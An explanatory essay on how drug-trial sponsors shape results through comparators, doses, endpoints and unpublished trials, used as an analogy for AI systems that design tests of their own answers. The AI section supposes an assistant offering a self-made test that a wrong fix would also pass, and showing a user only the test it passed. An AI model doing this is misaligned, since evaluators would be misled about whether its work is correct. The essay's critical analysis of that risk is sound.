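# Drug trials designed by their sponsors, and what they predict for AI systems that design tests of their own answers

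## How drug trials are designed, and why they resemble an AI testing its own answers

A clinical trial is a study in which researchers give people a treatment and measure what happens to them. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use trials to decide whether a company may sell a new drug, and doctors later use them to decide whether to prescribe it. The company that makes the drug is usually the trial's sponsor, the party that pays for the trial and designs it.

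An AI system can end up in much the same role when it answers a question and also provides a test that people can run to check that answer. Researchers have studied the drug version for far longer, so it is easier to examine first.

### One drug, from volunteers to approval

Suzetrigine, a painkiller from Vertex Pharmaceuticals, is a convenient example because it is recent and its trials are simple. It blocks NaV1.8, a sodium channel that nerves outside the brain use to carry pain signals. The FDA approved it in January 2025 for moderate to severe acute pain in adults.

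Drugs reach that point through numbered phases. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) describes testing that usually starts outside humans, then moves through phases I, II and III in people, with more participants in each phase. After approval, companies run phase IV partly to watch for harms and partly to produce marketing material. Phase I often enrolls healthy volunteers. The UK Health Research Authority's *A Phase 1 Single- and Multiple-dose Escalation Study of VX‑993* describes healthy adults taking single and repeated doses of another Vertex painkiller. The doses rise in steps while researchers check safety and measure how the body handles the drug.

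Vertex found its dose in phase II. Jones, Correll and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Inhibition of NaV1.8 with VX-548 for Acute Pain*, gave suzetrigine (then code-named VX-548) to patients after abdominoplasty (a tummy tuck) or bunion surgery. They tried three dose levels, and only the highest relieved pain better than an inert tablet. Vertex then tested that dose in two phase III trials, one with 1,118 abdominoplasty patients and the other with 1,073 bunion surgery patients. These were the pivotal trials, the ones on which the regulator's decision mainly rests.

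### The decisions in the protocol

A trial's written plan is called its protocol. The *SPIRIT 2025 Statement*, a standard checklist for protocols, lists 34 items they should cover at minimum, but a few choices determine most of what a trial can show.

One design choice is the comparator, which is whatever the control group receives. Vertex used two: an inert placebo tablet and a tablet combining the opioid hydrocodone with acetaminophen, which Americans know as Vicodin. It did not use an anti-inflammatory such as ibuprofen as a comparator, although doctors commonly give those drugs for the same pain. Patients in every group could, however, take ibuprofen as a "rescue" drug when their assigned tablets didn't relieve enough pain.

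Trial designers also choose the dose for both sides of the comparison. Patients on the opioid got 5 mg of hydrocodone every six hours. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER, 2025), an American non-profit that assesses new drugs, judged this to be less than doctors typically prescribe after surgery.

The patients were adults up to 80 with at least moderate pain after the operation. The supplement to the published trials (Bertoch et al., 2025) lists several pages of exclusions, including serious heart or lung disease, sleep apnoea and recent drug misuse. The choice of operations narrowed the group further. According to the FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots*, 98% of the abdominoplasty patients and 85% of the bunion patients were women. *Chasing the Wrong Door for 30 Years*, a review of the drug's history, lists the "deliberate choice of homogenous pain models" among the reasons suzetrigine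 won approval where similar drugs had not. Choosing uniform patients is legitimate because it makes a real effect easier to see, but it leaves more doubt about how far the effect extends to other patients.

The primary endpoint is the outcome the sponsor chooses in advance to decide whether a trial succeeded. Vertex chose a running total of pain relief over 48 hours. Patients scored their pain from 0 to 10 at each check. Researchers multiplied each drop from the starting score by the hours since the previous check, then added up the results. The deciding comparison was with placebo, and suzetrigine scored higher in both trials, with 118.4 against 70.1 after abdominoplasty and 99.9 against 70.6 after bunion surgery. Averaged over the 48 hours, suzetrigine lowered the pain score by about one point more than placebo did after abdominoplasty, and by about 0.6 of a point more after bunion surgery.

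Two days is long enough to see whether a drug dulls surgical pain but, as ICER noted, too short to see whether it changes a patient's chance of developing chronic pain. Vertex did follow 256 patients who took the drug for up to 14 days, but that study had no control group.

The analysis plan can affect a trial's result. At least 80% of patients in every group took ibuprofen as a rescue drug at some point, so Vertex's statisticians had to decide how to handle the pain scores recorded afterwards. To estimate what suzetrigine would do alone, they replaced each score in the six hours after a rescue dose with the last score before it. Suzetrigine's advantage over placebo was almost the same with the real scores, but the choice mattered more in the comparison with the opioid. After bunion surgery, suzetrigine did clearly worse than the opioid in the main analysis, trailing by 20.2 points. With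 the real scores it trailed by 11.8 points, and the margin of error included zero.

The last step is publication. Sponsors now usually register a trial, entering its design and endpoints in a public database before patients enrol. Leading medical journals have required this since 2005, as Oostrom recounts. Vertex's pivotal trials are registered, and *Suzetrigine, a Non-Opioid NaV1.8 Inhibitor* (Bertoch, D'Aunno and colleagues, 2025) states that neither trial showed suzetrigine to be better than the opioid. Its conclusion calls pain reduction on the two drugs "similar", which is generous, because failing to show that one drug is better does not show that the two are equal. That takes a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a drug is not worse than its comparator by more than a margin fixed in advance, and ICER found no sign that Vertex had planned the trials that way. The word "similar"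 does have some support, since patients on the two drugs reported nearly the same drop in pain at the 48-hour mark itself.

### Who decides, and who may object

Nearly all of these choices belong to the sponsor. The international rulebook for running trials, in EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), puts trial design first in its list of the sponsor's responsibilities. (EMA is the European Medicines Agency, the FDA's counterpart.)

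People other than the sponsor also influence a trial's design. An ethics committee must approve the trial and can refuse one that exposes patients to risk for little knowledge. Regulators can tell a sponsor beforehand what evidence they expect, though their approval rules give it considerable discretion. The doctors who run the trial can decline to take part. Patients occasionally force a change. *Randomised trials in context* (Pearce, Raman and Turner, 2015) describes how AIDS activists in the 1980s objected to trials that excluded anyone who had already tried other medicines, and won looser entry rules.

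The bluntest objections to suzetrigine's trials came after the FDA had approved the drug. ICER put its review to an independent panel, which voted at a public meeting. ICER's *Report at a Glance* (2025) records that all 14 members found the evidence inadequate to show a net health benefit over anti-inflammatories, and 12 of 14 found it inadequate to show one over opioids. The panel split seven to seven on whether the evidence showed a benefit over no systemic painkiller, the comparison Vertex had tested most directly. The trials were over by then, so the panel could only regret that they had no ibuprofen group. ICER's report asked Vertex to run a trial against high-dose anti-inflammatories.

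### What randomisation and blinding can and cannot do

None of these complaints is about sloppy work. The pivotal trials were randomised, so chance alone decided which treatment each patient got. With enough patients, this makes the groups similar in age, temperament and other traits, including ones nobody thought to measure. If one group then reports less pain, the treatment is the most likely explanation.

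The trials were also double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the staff treating them knew who was taking what. This is essential for an outcome as subjective as pain, since people who know they are getting the new drug may well report feeling better. Patients take suzetrigine every 12 hours and the opioid tablet every six, so the dosing schedules had to be disguised. According to the registry entry for the bunion trial, reproduced in Veeva's *Evaluation of Efficacy and Safety of VX-548 for Acute Pain*, patients on suzetrigine also took dummy opioid tablets, and patients on the opioid took dummies as well.

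Both methods protect the fairness of the sponsor's chosen comparison, whether or not that comparison is useful. For a patient going home after bunion surgery whose doctor would ordinarily suggest ibuprofen, the standard of care (the treatment informed doctors would give outside the trial) is an anti-inflammatory. She wants to know whether suzetrigine would work better, but the trials can't show this, even though they carefully randomised more than two thousand patients. ICER tried to fill the gap by comparing suzetrigine with anti-inflammatories indirectly, through other trials that had used a placebo. Its estimate very slightly favoured suzetrigine, but the margin of error was wide enough that either drug could be better.

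Pearce and colleagues report that industry trials score at least as well as others on the usual quality checks, such as proper blinding, yet favour the funder's product more often. The checks do not cover problems such as giving the rival drug at the wrong dose.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, whose argument Pearce and colleagues discuss, holds that a randomised trial on its own shows only that the treatment worked in some of the people studied, and that applying the result to other people takes further evidence. Others reply that such evidence is often easy to find, and that doctors should presume a result carries over unless they have a specific reason for doubt. The second view seems about right for suzetrigine in men. The trials included few men, so the evidence is limited, but those who had bunion surgery benefited at least as much as the women. The presumption doesn't help establish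 how suzetrigine compares with ibuprofen, because none of the trials tested one against the other.

### Why sponsors design the trials at all

Someone has to test a new drug, and there are good reasons for its maker to do it. The maker knows the drug best, including its chemistry, its likely side effects, and which doses failed in phase II. It is also the party that wants the drug developed and is willing to pay. Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage trial at $35 million, and cites an estimate of $2.6 billion in research spending for each approved drug, including spending on drugs that failed. Other industries have similar arrangements. Carmakers run fuel-economy tests on their own vehicles, and sunscreen makers pay the laboratories that test their lotions.

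It is safe to say that industry funds most drug trials, but estimates of its share depend on what is counted. Oostrom cites an estimate that industry funds 70% of clinical trials. The Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI, 2025) puts the share at 39%, or 3,155 of the 7,993 trials with an American site that began in 2018, but it counts every sort of intervention, including behavioural programmes that no drug company would fund. For cancer trials, The ASCO Post's *In Cancer Trials, Federal and Industry Sponsors Play Complementary Roles* reports 82%, but only because the researchers compared industry with the federal government and left out universities and charities.

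ASRA's *Suzetrigine as a Non-Opioid Analgesic* (2025), a critique from a society of anaesthetists, points out that Vertex, the drug's maker, had funded every trial of suzetrigine published up to then. This is normal for a new drug, but it means that nobody else had yet chosen what to compare the drug with. This matters because drugs tend to look better in trials sponsored by their makers.

### The AI case

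Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a developer asks an AI system to find out why. The system answers that the payment code retries incorrectly after a lost connection. It supplies a corrected version and a small program that simulates ten thousand purchases and counts the double charges. The developer runs the program and gets zero, as does a colleague on another machine.

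The result is reproducible but may be worthless, because the old, faulty code would also score zero if the simulated connection never drops. Such a test has a high false-pass rate, which is the probability that a wrong answer passes.

Vertex's trials were much better than that. They included a placebo group, so a drug that did nothing would very probably have failed. If the simulated connection sometimes drops, the old code fails, as it should. But a "correction" that only turns retries off will pass, and the shop will lose every sale in which the first attempt fails. This test is closer to suzetrigine's trials, which distinguished the drug from a placebo but left open whether patients should choose it over other treatments. Running the simulation a hundred more times would not help the developer choose between corrections, just as another placebo trial would not help the bunion patient choose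 between painkillers.

The test need not be a program. The system might propose a laboratory experiment, or a design for people to build and switch on. The reasons for letting it specify the test are also familiar. It has the details of the answer to hand, and the developer went to it to save time in the first place. The roles line up like this:

| Role | Drug trial | AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is being judged | The product (suzetrigine) | The answer (the corrected payment code) |
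| Who designs the test | The sponsor (Vertex) | The answerer (the AI system) |
| The test | A pivotal trial | A self-designed test (the simulation) |
| Who decides on the strength of it | The regulator (the FDA) | The evaluator (the developer) |

The comparison is inexact in places, most visibly in the timing of outside review. Vertex had to submit its protocol to ethics committees before it could treat any patients. The developer gets the answer and the test in the same reply, and unless she reads the simulation's code, no person has looked at how it works.

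## How often trials favour their sponsor, and why

Trials sponsored by a drug's maker favour the drug more often than trials funded by someone else. Researchers have checked this repeatedly for more than twenty years. The broadest summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding.

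The reviewers found a risk ratio of 1.27 for favourable results. A risk ratio is one group's rate divided by another's, so if 60% of independently funded studies favoured the product, about 76% of industry studies would. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) ran from 1.17 to 1.37, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The reviewers also compared conclusions, meaning how each study's authors judged their own findings. The ratio for favourable conclusions was slightly higher, at 1.34, though the reviewers rated that evidence as weaker.

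Six of the papers also compared studies' conclusions with their results. The two agreed less often in industry studies (risk ratio 0.83), so a doctor who reads only the conclusions gets a further bias in addition to the one in the data. Vertex's description of suzetrigine and the opioid as "similar" is a mild example. The reviewers had only four papers on side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made any difference.

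Cochrane searched the literature up to February 2015, and the 2017 version of its review was still on its site in August 2026. Newer data look much the same. Gazendam, Slawaska-Eng and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, collected 157 trials of biologics (drugs made from living organisms) published in three leading medical journals between 2018 and 2020. Among the trials whose main outcome they could assess, the result was significantly positive in 85% of the industry-funded trials and 67% of the others.

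### What a quality checklist can miss

Cochrane's reviewers also found that sloppy work doesn't explain why industry trials favour their sponsors. The standard checklists for "risk of bias" cover items such as how researchers generated the random sequence, whether staff could foresee the next patient's treatment, and how many patients researchers lost track of. Industry trials did about as well as others on these items and better on blinding (risk ratio 1.25). The reviewers concluded that industry trials have a bias that the checklists can't explain.

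An assessor fills in the checklist for one published trial at a time. She misses a badly chosen or underdosed rival drug, and she can't see trials that nobody published. If a company ran several flawless trials of a useless drug and published only the one that came out positive by luck, she would correctly give that trial top marks on every item.

### Which company paid

Trials that compare two active treatments are useful for studying sponsorship because both treatments usually have an owner. In *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015) took a random half of the trials published in 2011 and kept the 319 that compared active treatments in at least 100 patients. Companies funded 182 of these trials, which included 82% of all the patients. The newer treatment had favourable results in 82% of the industry-funded trials and 63% of the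 others.

The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 2.8, which looks far larger than Cochrane's 1.27 but isn't. Odds are the number of favourable trials divided by the number of unfavourable ones, and when most trials are favourable, the odds ratio is much bigger than the ratio of the plain percentages. Dividing 82 by 63 gives 1.3, about the same as Cochrane's figure. (Industry-funded non-inferiority trials did better still, with 55 favourable results out of 57.)

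Most of these trials compared products from different companies, but those companies almost never shared the cost or monitored each other by sponsoring a trial together. Only 23 of the industry trials had more than one company as a sponsor, and in most of those the co-sponsors jointly owned a drug, or one of them owned both drugs, or one sold a background treatment that every patient received. Flacco and colleagues found just three trials in which two companies each owned one of the rival treatments and both supported the comparison.

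*Outcome reporting among drug trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl, 2010) took its trials from the American public registry instead of from journals. It followed 546 trials of five kinds of drug, including antidepressants and cholesterol drugs, to publication. According to Pearce and colleagues, the results were favourable in 85% of trials with an industry sponsor and 50% of those with a government sponsor. For trials with a non-profit sponsor, the figure was 72% overall, 85% for those with some industry money and 62% for those without.

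These comparisons are between industry-funded trials and all others. That can hide the effect when several companies sell similar drugs, as happened with cholesterol-lowering statins. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 trials that compared a statin with another statin or a different kind of drug. The "test drug" was the newer statin, or the only statin if the other drug wasn't one. Industry-funded trials as a whole were no more likely than the others to favour the test drug.

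Among the 95 industry-funded trials, however, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were about 20 times higher when its own maker had funded the trial, and the odds of a favourable conclusion were about 35 times higher. Both figures are very imprecise (the interval for results runs from 4 to 93), but even the low end is large. This is consistent with the earlier finding if each company's trials favour its own drug, since trials from the makers of newer and older drugs would then roughly cancel out.

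Over a third of the 192 trials named no funder, which could distort these numbers. Bero and colleagues calculated that the pattern would disappear only if the rival company had secretly paid for nearly all of the 29 undisclosed trials whose conclusions favoured the test drug, and the test drug's maker had paid for nearly all of the 45 whose conclusions did not, which is hard to believe. They also found that properly blinded trials were less likely to favour the test drug, so the checklist items do matter, but they don't explain the sponsor's advantage.

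### Companies test drugs they expect to work

At least part of this has an innocent explanation. Before a sponsor designs its large randomised trials, it has already collected a great deal of data and dropped its least promising candidates, as Fries and Krishnan's diagram of drug development illustrates. Vertex, for example, knew which dose of suzetrigine had worked in phase II before it began phase III. A company could therefore win most of its late trials because it is good at picking drugs.

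However, the explanation creates an ethical difficulty. The usual justification for letting chance decide patients' treatment in a randomised trial is that nobody knows which treatment is better, a state ethicists call equipoise. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* describes two versions. Charles Fried required the individual investigator to be indifferent between the treatments, while Benjamin Freedman required only that the medical community as a whole be undecided, even if a particular doctor has a preference. Under either version, a patient who agrees to randomisation isn't knowingly accepting worse care.

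If trials start from uncertainty about which treatment is better, new treatments should do better in about half of them across many trials. Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues tested this in 2000 with 136 trials of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The new treatment did better in 47% of the trials funded by non-profit organisations, and in 74% of those funded wholly or partly by profit-making ones. Djulbegovic's group suspected that companies were running comparisons whose outcome wasn't really in doubt, and urged them to choose more suitable control treatments.

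Fries and Krishnan (2004), in *Equipoise, design bias, and randomized controlled trials*, read 45 summaries of industry-sponsored trials from a rheumatology conference, and all 45 favoured the sponsor's drug. They attributed this to "design bias", meaning that sponsors use early data to design trials that will probably succeed. But they didn't conclude that the trials were unethical. They thought equipoise was the wrong standard, since few trials, if any, would meet a strict definition of it.

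Other ethicists have defended a looser version of equipoise. *Rejoinder*, part of a debate on trials that adjust their randomisation as results come in, argues that equipoise never required a 50/50 split of opinion. If 40% of experts favour a treatment and may properly give it to their own patients, it can't be wrong to let chance assign some patients to it. *Ethics of randomised controlled trials* (2004), a reply to Fries and Krishnan, argues instead that sponsors are often interested in different outcomes from patients and doctors, so an industry trial can fail to address what doctors are unsure about.

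That last objection seems the strongest. A company can be almost certain that its painkiller will beat a placebo while doctors remain unsure whether it beats ibuprofen. A trial against placebo will then raise the sponsor's win rate without answering the doctors' question. So a win rate of 74%, or even 45 out of 45, could come from good drugs or from easy comparisons.

Flacco and colleagues listed four possible reasons for the industry's success: more rigorous trials, better drug candidates, designs that secure a good result, and failure to publish bad results. They judged it impossible at the time to say how much each contributed.

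### The same drugs under different sponsors

Oostrom ruled out one of these explanations by comparing trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. If a drug does better in the trials its maker paid for, the maker's skill at picking drugs can't be the reason, because the drug is the same in every trial.

Oostrom's opening example is the antidepressant Effexor, which Wyeth introduced in 1993 to compete with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in twelve of the fourteen trials comparing the two drugs that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding. All were randomised and double-blind. Seventeen trials can't prove much, since a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight even if funding made no difference, so Oostrom assembled many more.

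She started with two large collections of trials, one of antidepressants and one of antipsychotics, and found the original reports. This gave her 509 published trials with 1,215 treatment groups. She counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer had funded the trial, if an author worked for the company or declared a financial tie to it, or if the data came from the company's website. For antidepressants, she measured success as the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half at eight weeks, or at the closest time the trial allowed.

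Her calculation for paroxetine, sold as Paxil, shows how the method works:

| Trials of paroxetine against placebo | Improved on paroxetine | Improved on placebo | Advantage of paroxetine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker involved | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Maker not involved | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The advantage was 14 percentage points larger with sponsorship. This difference is a clear illustration but weak evidence, because the top row averages 29 paroxetine groups and the bottom row contains only one. The other comparisons vary widely. Sponsorship went with a larger advantage for four of the five drugs that Oostrom could compare with placebo this way, in 18 of 25 pairings of antidepressants, and in nine of 12 pairings of antipsychotics.

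To combine everything she used a regression, which in simplified form is:

*efficacy = β × sponsored + a separate constant for each drug in each pairing + controls + noise*

"Sponsored" is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if not. The separate constants account for how well Effexor, for example, usually does against Prozac, so each trial is compared only with other trials of the same two drugs. β is the sponsorship effect, the gain in a drug's reported efficacy when its maker sponsors the trial. The controls are the year of publication and the type of rating scale.

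Oostrom estimated β, the effect of sponsorship, at 0.17 standard deviations. That is about half of the 0.35 by which the average treatment group beat the placebo or weakest group it was compared with. Her standard error implies a range of roughly 0.07 to 0.27, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Sponsored drugs were also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage, and 28 points more likely to be the best performer in their trial.

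This method doesn't rule out the innocent explanation that some drugs were approved because they did well in early trials by chance. Their later results would be worse, just as independent researchers began to test them. Oostrom adjusted for the time since approval, which lowered the effect to 0.14, and dropped all trials from before approval, which lowered it to 0.15. Chance results in early trials therefore explain at most a little of the effect.

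The estimate is more sensitive to other choices. It falls to 0.10 when Oostrom gives larger trials more weight, and also when she leaves out trials from before 1991. For antipsychotics alone it is 0.09, which could be zero. But it rises to 0.25 for pairings that only companies had tested, which matches what Bero and colleagues saw with statins. Oostrom's explanation is sensible. Two competing companies each have a reason to favour their own drug, whereas a government agency has no reason to favour either.

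### Trials that never appeared

Oostrom divides the possible causes into those that act before the data are in, which she calls trial design, and those that act afterwards. The main suspected cause in the second group is publication bias, the distortion that arises when favourable results are more likely to be published. An AI system could do something similar by trying several tests of its answer and showing the user only one that it passed.

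She also had data on 77 unpublished trials from regulators, registries and company disclosures, so she could see which kinds of result were missing from the published record. When a company had sponsored the drug, a result one standard deviation better made publication about 15 percentage points more likely. For drugs without a sponsor in the trial, the increase was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

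Working out how much of the sponsorship effect this explains is harder, because most unpublished trials never surface at all. Oostrom estimated their number from the public registry. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials that researchers had registered between 2006 and 2010, she had results for only 23%, so she assumed that each trial she could see stood for about four. She then added copies of the 77 known unpublished trials to her data and recalculated the effect:

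| Assumption about unpublished trials | Fall in the sponsorship effect |
|---|---|
| Only the 77 known ones exist | 20% |
| Each of the 77 stands for four | About 50% |
| Each trial in the whole sample, published or not, stands for four | About 90% |

The 90% figure depends the most on untested assumptions. To reach it, Oostrom had to count every known unpublished trial nineteen times, so a few dozen trials stand in for well over a thousand that remain hidden. She assumes that the hidden trials resemble the known ones, that the registry lists every trial conducted after 2005, and that her sample contains every registered trial that will ever be published. Some registered trials may also have ended before producing any results, rather than having their results withheld. She calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and notes that the margins of error are large. It is fair to conclude that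 unpublished trials explain a substantial part of the effect, but the estimate varies from half to 90% depending on the assumptions.

More direct evidence comes from the FDA's files. A company seeking approval must report all its phase II and III trials to the FDA, which receives each trial's plan before the trial starts. Researchers can therefore compare the FDA's records with the published results. Erick Turner and colleagues first did this in 2008 for twelve antidepressants. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer ones.

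The FDA's files on the twelve older drugs contained 74 trials, and the agency judged half of them positive. Journals reported nearly all of the positive trials accurately. Of the other 37, only four were published as failures or doubtful results. The rest were either unpublished or published in a form that suggested success. The combined effect size over placebo was 0.41 in the published trials and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published trials overstated the drugs' benefit by about a third.

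The inflation differed greatly between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, a reanalysis of the 2008 data, reports that using FDA files instead of journal articles lowered the estimated effect by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) but by 41% for nefazodone. A doctor relying on published trials would therefore have misjudged how the drugs compared, as well as overestimating their average effect.

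Journals reported trials of the four newer drugs, approved between 2008 and 2013, more accurately than trials of the older drugs. Of the 30 trials, 15 were positive, and journals reported all of these accurately. They also reported seven of the 15 negative trials accurately, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The effect size was 0.29 in journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, half the earlier gap. The gap disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but this method favours positive results because the agency tends to approve the doses that succeeded.

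The remaining problems involved only two of the drugs. Five of the seven trials of vilazodone failed, and none of those five was published in a journal. Two failed trials of desvenlafaxine were published, but only in a joint paper that pooled their patients and used a different statistical method for dropouts. The pooled result was significant and appeared in the abstract, while the separate results began on the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same two trials using the results the FDA had reported, they found no significant benefit.

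Companies can also make a drug look better by publishing good results more than once. Pearce and colleagues describe a review of 84 published trials of ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, in which 28% of the data on treated patients were duplicates. Anyone who pooled those trials without noticing would have counted some patients twice. They also cite a comparison from Sweden, where the regulator had data on 42 trials of five antidepressants. Nineteen of the 21 positive trials appeared in papers of their own, compared with six of the 21 negative ones.

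If hidden trials cause most of the sponsorship effect, the effect should shrink once trials become harder to hide. Oostrom tested this using the journals' 2005 registration rule. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 in trials published before the rule and about 0.07 in those published after it. Registered trials showed almost no sponsorship effect, but they made up only 12% of her sample, and their difference from unregistered trials was borderline significant.

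This fits her account of the causes quite well, because registering a trial leaves the sponsor free to choose the drugs, doses and patients. But other things changed besides registration. American law began to require companies to report results, and researchers and journalists were paying much more attention to missing trials. Turner and colleagues think the rules probably played a major part in the improvement they found, but they allow that lawsuits and bad publicity might have had much the same effect.

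### What Oostrom's study shows about design

Oostrom also found that trial design explained little of the sponsorship effect. She recorded seven features: the number of patients, the length of the trial, the dose, how ill the patients were at the start, their average age, the share who were women, and the share who dropped out. Among trials of the same drug pair, the sponsored ones had slightly older patients but were otherwise similar to the rest. Adjusting for all seven features reduced the sponsorship effect only from 0.17 to 0.16.

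In her more careful test, she first used the features to predict how well each drug would do in each trial, allowing for features that help one drug more than another. She then checked whether companies tended to run trials with features that favoured their own drug. Based on the predictions, these choices would produce a sponsorship effect of 0.006, or 4% of the actual one.

The 4% estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from −38% to 45%. A negative value would mean that sponsors' choices slightly hurt their own drugs. The data are therefore compatible with these features contributing nothing or nearly half. Missing information may be part of the reason. The dose was unavailable for 23% of the treatment groups and the share of women for 45%, and Oostrom filled the gaps with averages, which makes real differences harder to detect.

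Oostrom mentions other design choices that her calculation left out, including patients' willingness to keep taking their tablets, their other illnesses, and how closely staff monitored them. She also applied the same measure of success to every trial, whatever the sponsor had chosen as its primary endpoint. This was right for her purposes, but any advantage a company gained by picking a convenient endpoint doesn't show up in her results.

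Flattering trials may also be unusually hard to design in psychiatry, as Oostrom points out, because nobody can predict very well which patients will respond. Researchers still argue about design there, and she describes a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy that an independent review had found helpful for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. The trial's investigators criticised the earlier studies for comparing the herb with inadequate doses of antidepressants. Critics replied that the Pfizer trial's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's keenest advocates didn't claim it worked for such patients.

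The choice of comparator is a bigger gap, because Oostrom's method holds it fixed. For example, she compares trials of Effexor against Prozac only with other trials of Effexor against Prozac. If a company avoids Prozac and tests its drug against something weaker, that decision can't affect her main estimate.

Oostrom separately tested whether companies chose weaker comparators than independent researchers did when testing the same drug. She judged each comparator by how well it had done in its other trials, and found that the companies' comparators were weaker by 0.13 standard deviations. It is less clear how much this helped the companies. When she compared all trials of the same drug without matching the comparators, the sponsorship effect was 0.18, hardly more than with matching, although she measured efficacy slightly differently in that version.

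Publishing every trial would not correct for a sponsor's choice of comparator and dose. The FDA's complete files on the older antidepressants show an advantage over placebo with an effect size of 0.31, but a doctor choosing between two antidepressants still needs a trial that compares them at doses fair to both.

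## What the drug is compared with, and at what dose

A trial measures the difference between two groups, so a sponsor can get a better result from a better drug or from a worse control group. It can use a placebo although a treatment exists, or a treatment that doctors have largely given up. It can also choose a strong rival and give patients too little of it, so that it works less well, or too much, so that it causes more side effects. (AI researchers can flatter a new method in much the same way, by comparing it with a badly tuned old one.)

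### Placebos and outdated treatments

The Declaration of Helsinki, an international code of medical ethics, requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one where one exists (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials*, 2023). Companies often have little commercial reason to do so. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* (2010) covers 577 trials that 15 of the most active companies registered in 2006. About a third used a placebo, and another 18% compared different doses or forms of the same drug. Two-thirds of the 577 trials tested only one company's products. Many of these trials were probably reasonable, but doctors can't use them to choose between companies' products.

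It can be hard to judge whether a placebo is a fair comparison. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, a critique of prostate cancer trials, discusses two that tested the hormone-blocking drugs abiraterone and enzalutamide against a placebo in men whose chemotherapy had stopped working. The critique accepts the placebo as defensible, but doctors already had several modestly effective treatments, so both trials probably overstated how much longer the new drugs kept men alive. The critique calls a placebo inappropriate in later trials that gave the same drugs before chemotherapy.

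In *Analysis of Control Arm Quality in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Hilal, Sonbol and Prasad (2019) examined the randomised trials behind 95 cancer drug approvals that the FDA granted between January 2013 and July 2018. They judged that 16 of the approvals (17%) rested on a trial with a "suboptimal" control group.

To decide whether a control group was suboptimal, the researchers looked up the published evidence and treatment guidelines as they stood a year before each trial began enrolling. They counted it as suboptimal if the trial's rules stopped doctors from choosing a recommended drug, if the protocol specified a treatment other than the recommended one, or if an earlier randomised trial had shown the control treatment to be worse than an available alternative.

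In 11 of the 16 cases, patients in the control group got a drug known to be inferior, or got one drug without the others that doctors would have combined it with. In one trial, they got a treatment they had already had, although repeating it was known not to help. In the other four, the control treatment was the "investigator's choice", which means each doctor picked it, as in ordinary practice, but only from the sponsor's list. Patients in the control group couldn't get the best drug if it wasn't on that list.

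A follow-up by Hilal, Gonzalez-Velez and Prasad (2020), *Limitations in Clinical Trials Leading to Anticancer Drug Approvals*, found a suboptimal control group in 31 of 122 trials (25%). All 122 were meant to show that a drug was better than its comparator, and they supported approvals between mid-2014 and mid-2019. The rise from 17% probably doesn't mean that trials got worse, because the two periods overlap and the second study added new uses of drugs already on sale and counted control treatments that were only "potentially inferior". The FDA later reversed one of the 31 approvals, after another trial failed to show that the drug was better than its comparator.

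The follow-up also looked at what happened to control patients once their first treatment stopped working. Pembrolizumab, an immune therapy, was already approved as a second treatment for lung cancer when its maker tested it as a first treatment. Doctors needed to know whether giving it early was better than giving it later. But the protocol did not provide for control patients to switch to it when their cancer progressed, so fewer of them got it at all. Hilal and colleagues found this fault in nine of the 122 trials.

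### Do weak comparators produce more wins?

Zhang and colleagues did a similar count in China, but they started from the public registry instead of from drug approvals, so they also included drugs that never reached the market. They compared the control groups in 453 late-stage cancer trials, which had received ethics approval between 2016 and 2021, with Chinese guidelines issued before each trial's ethics approval. Sixty trials, or 13%, had a suboptimal control group. Planned enrolment in those 60 trials was 18,610 patients in mainland China, though only those in the control groups would have had the weaker treatment.

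The 60 cases are not equally serious:

| Why the control was suboptimal | Trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The guideline didn't recommend it for that use | 35 | Chemotherapy plus placebo for a breast cancer with high levels of the protein HER2, when the guideline preferred drugs aimed at HER2 |
| It differed from the specific regimen recommended | 4 | Gemcitabine with oxaliplatin for bile duct cancer, when the guideline recommended gemcitabine with cisplatin |
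| The guideline recommended it, but ranked another treatment higher | 21 | Exemestane for a hormone-sensitive breast cancer, when the guideline ranked fulvestrant first |

The last group is the most debatable. Some Chinese guidelines give expensive treatments a lower grade even when they work well, so a trial could be marked down for using a good but expensive drug. But Zhang and colleagues were lenient in other ways. They passed 24 doubtful trials because American regulators had approved the control treatment, an influential American guideline listed it as standard, or Chinese guidelines recommended it later. They also checked which treatment the control group got, but not the dose.

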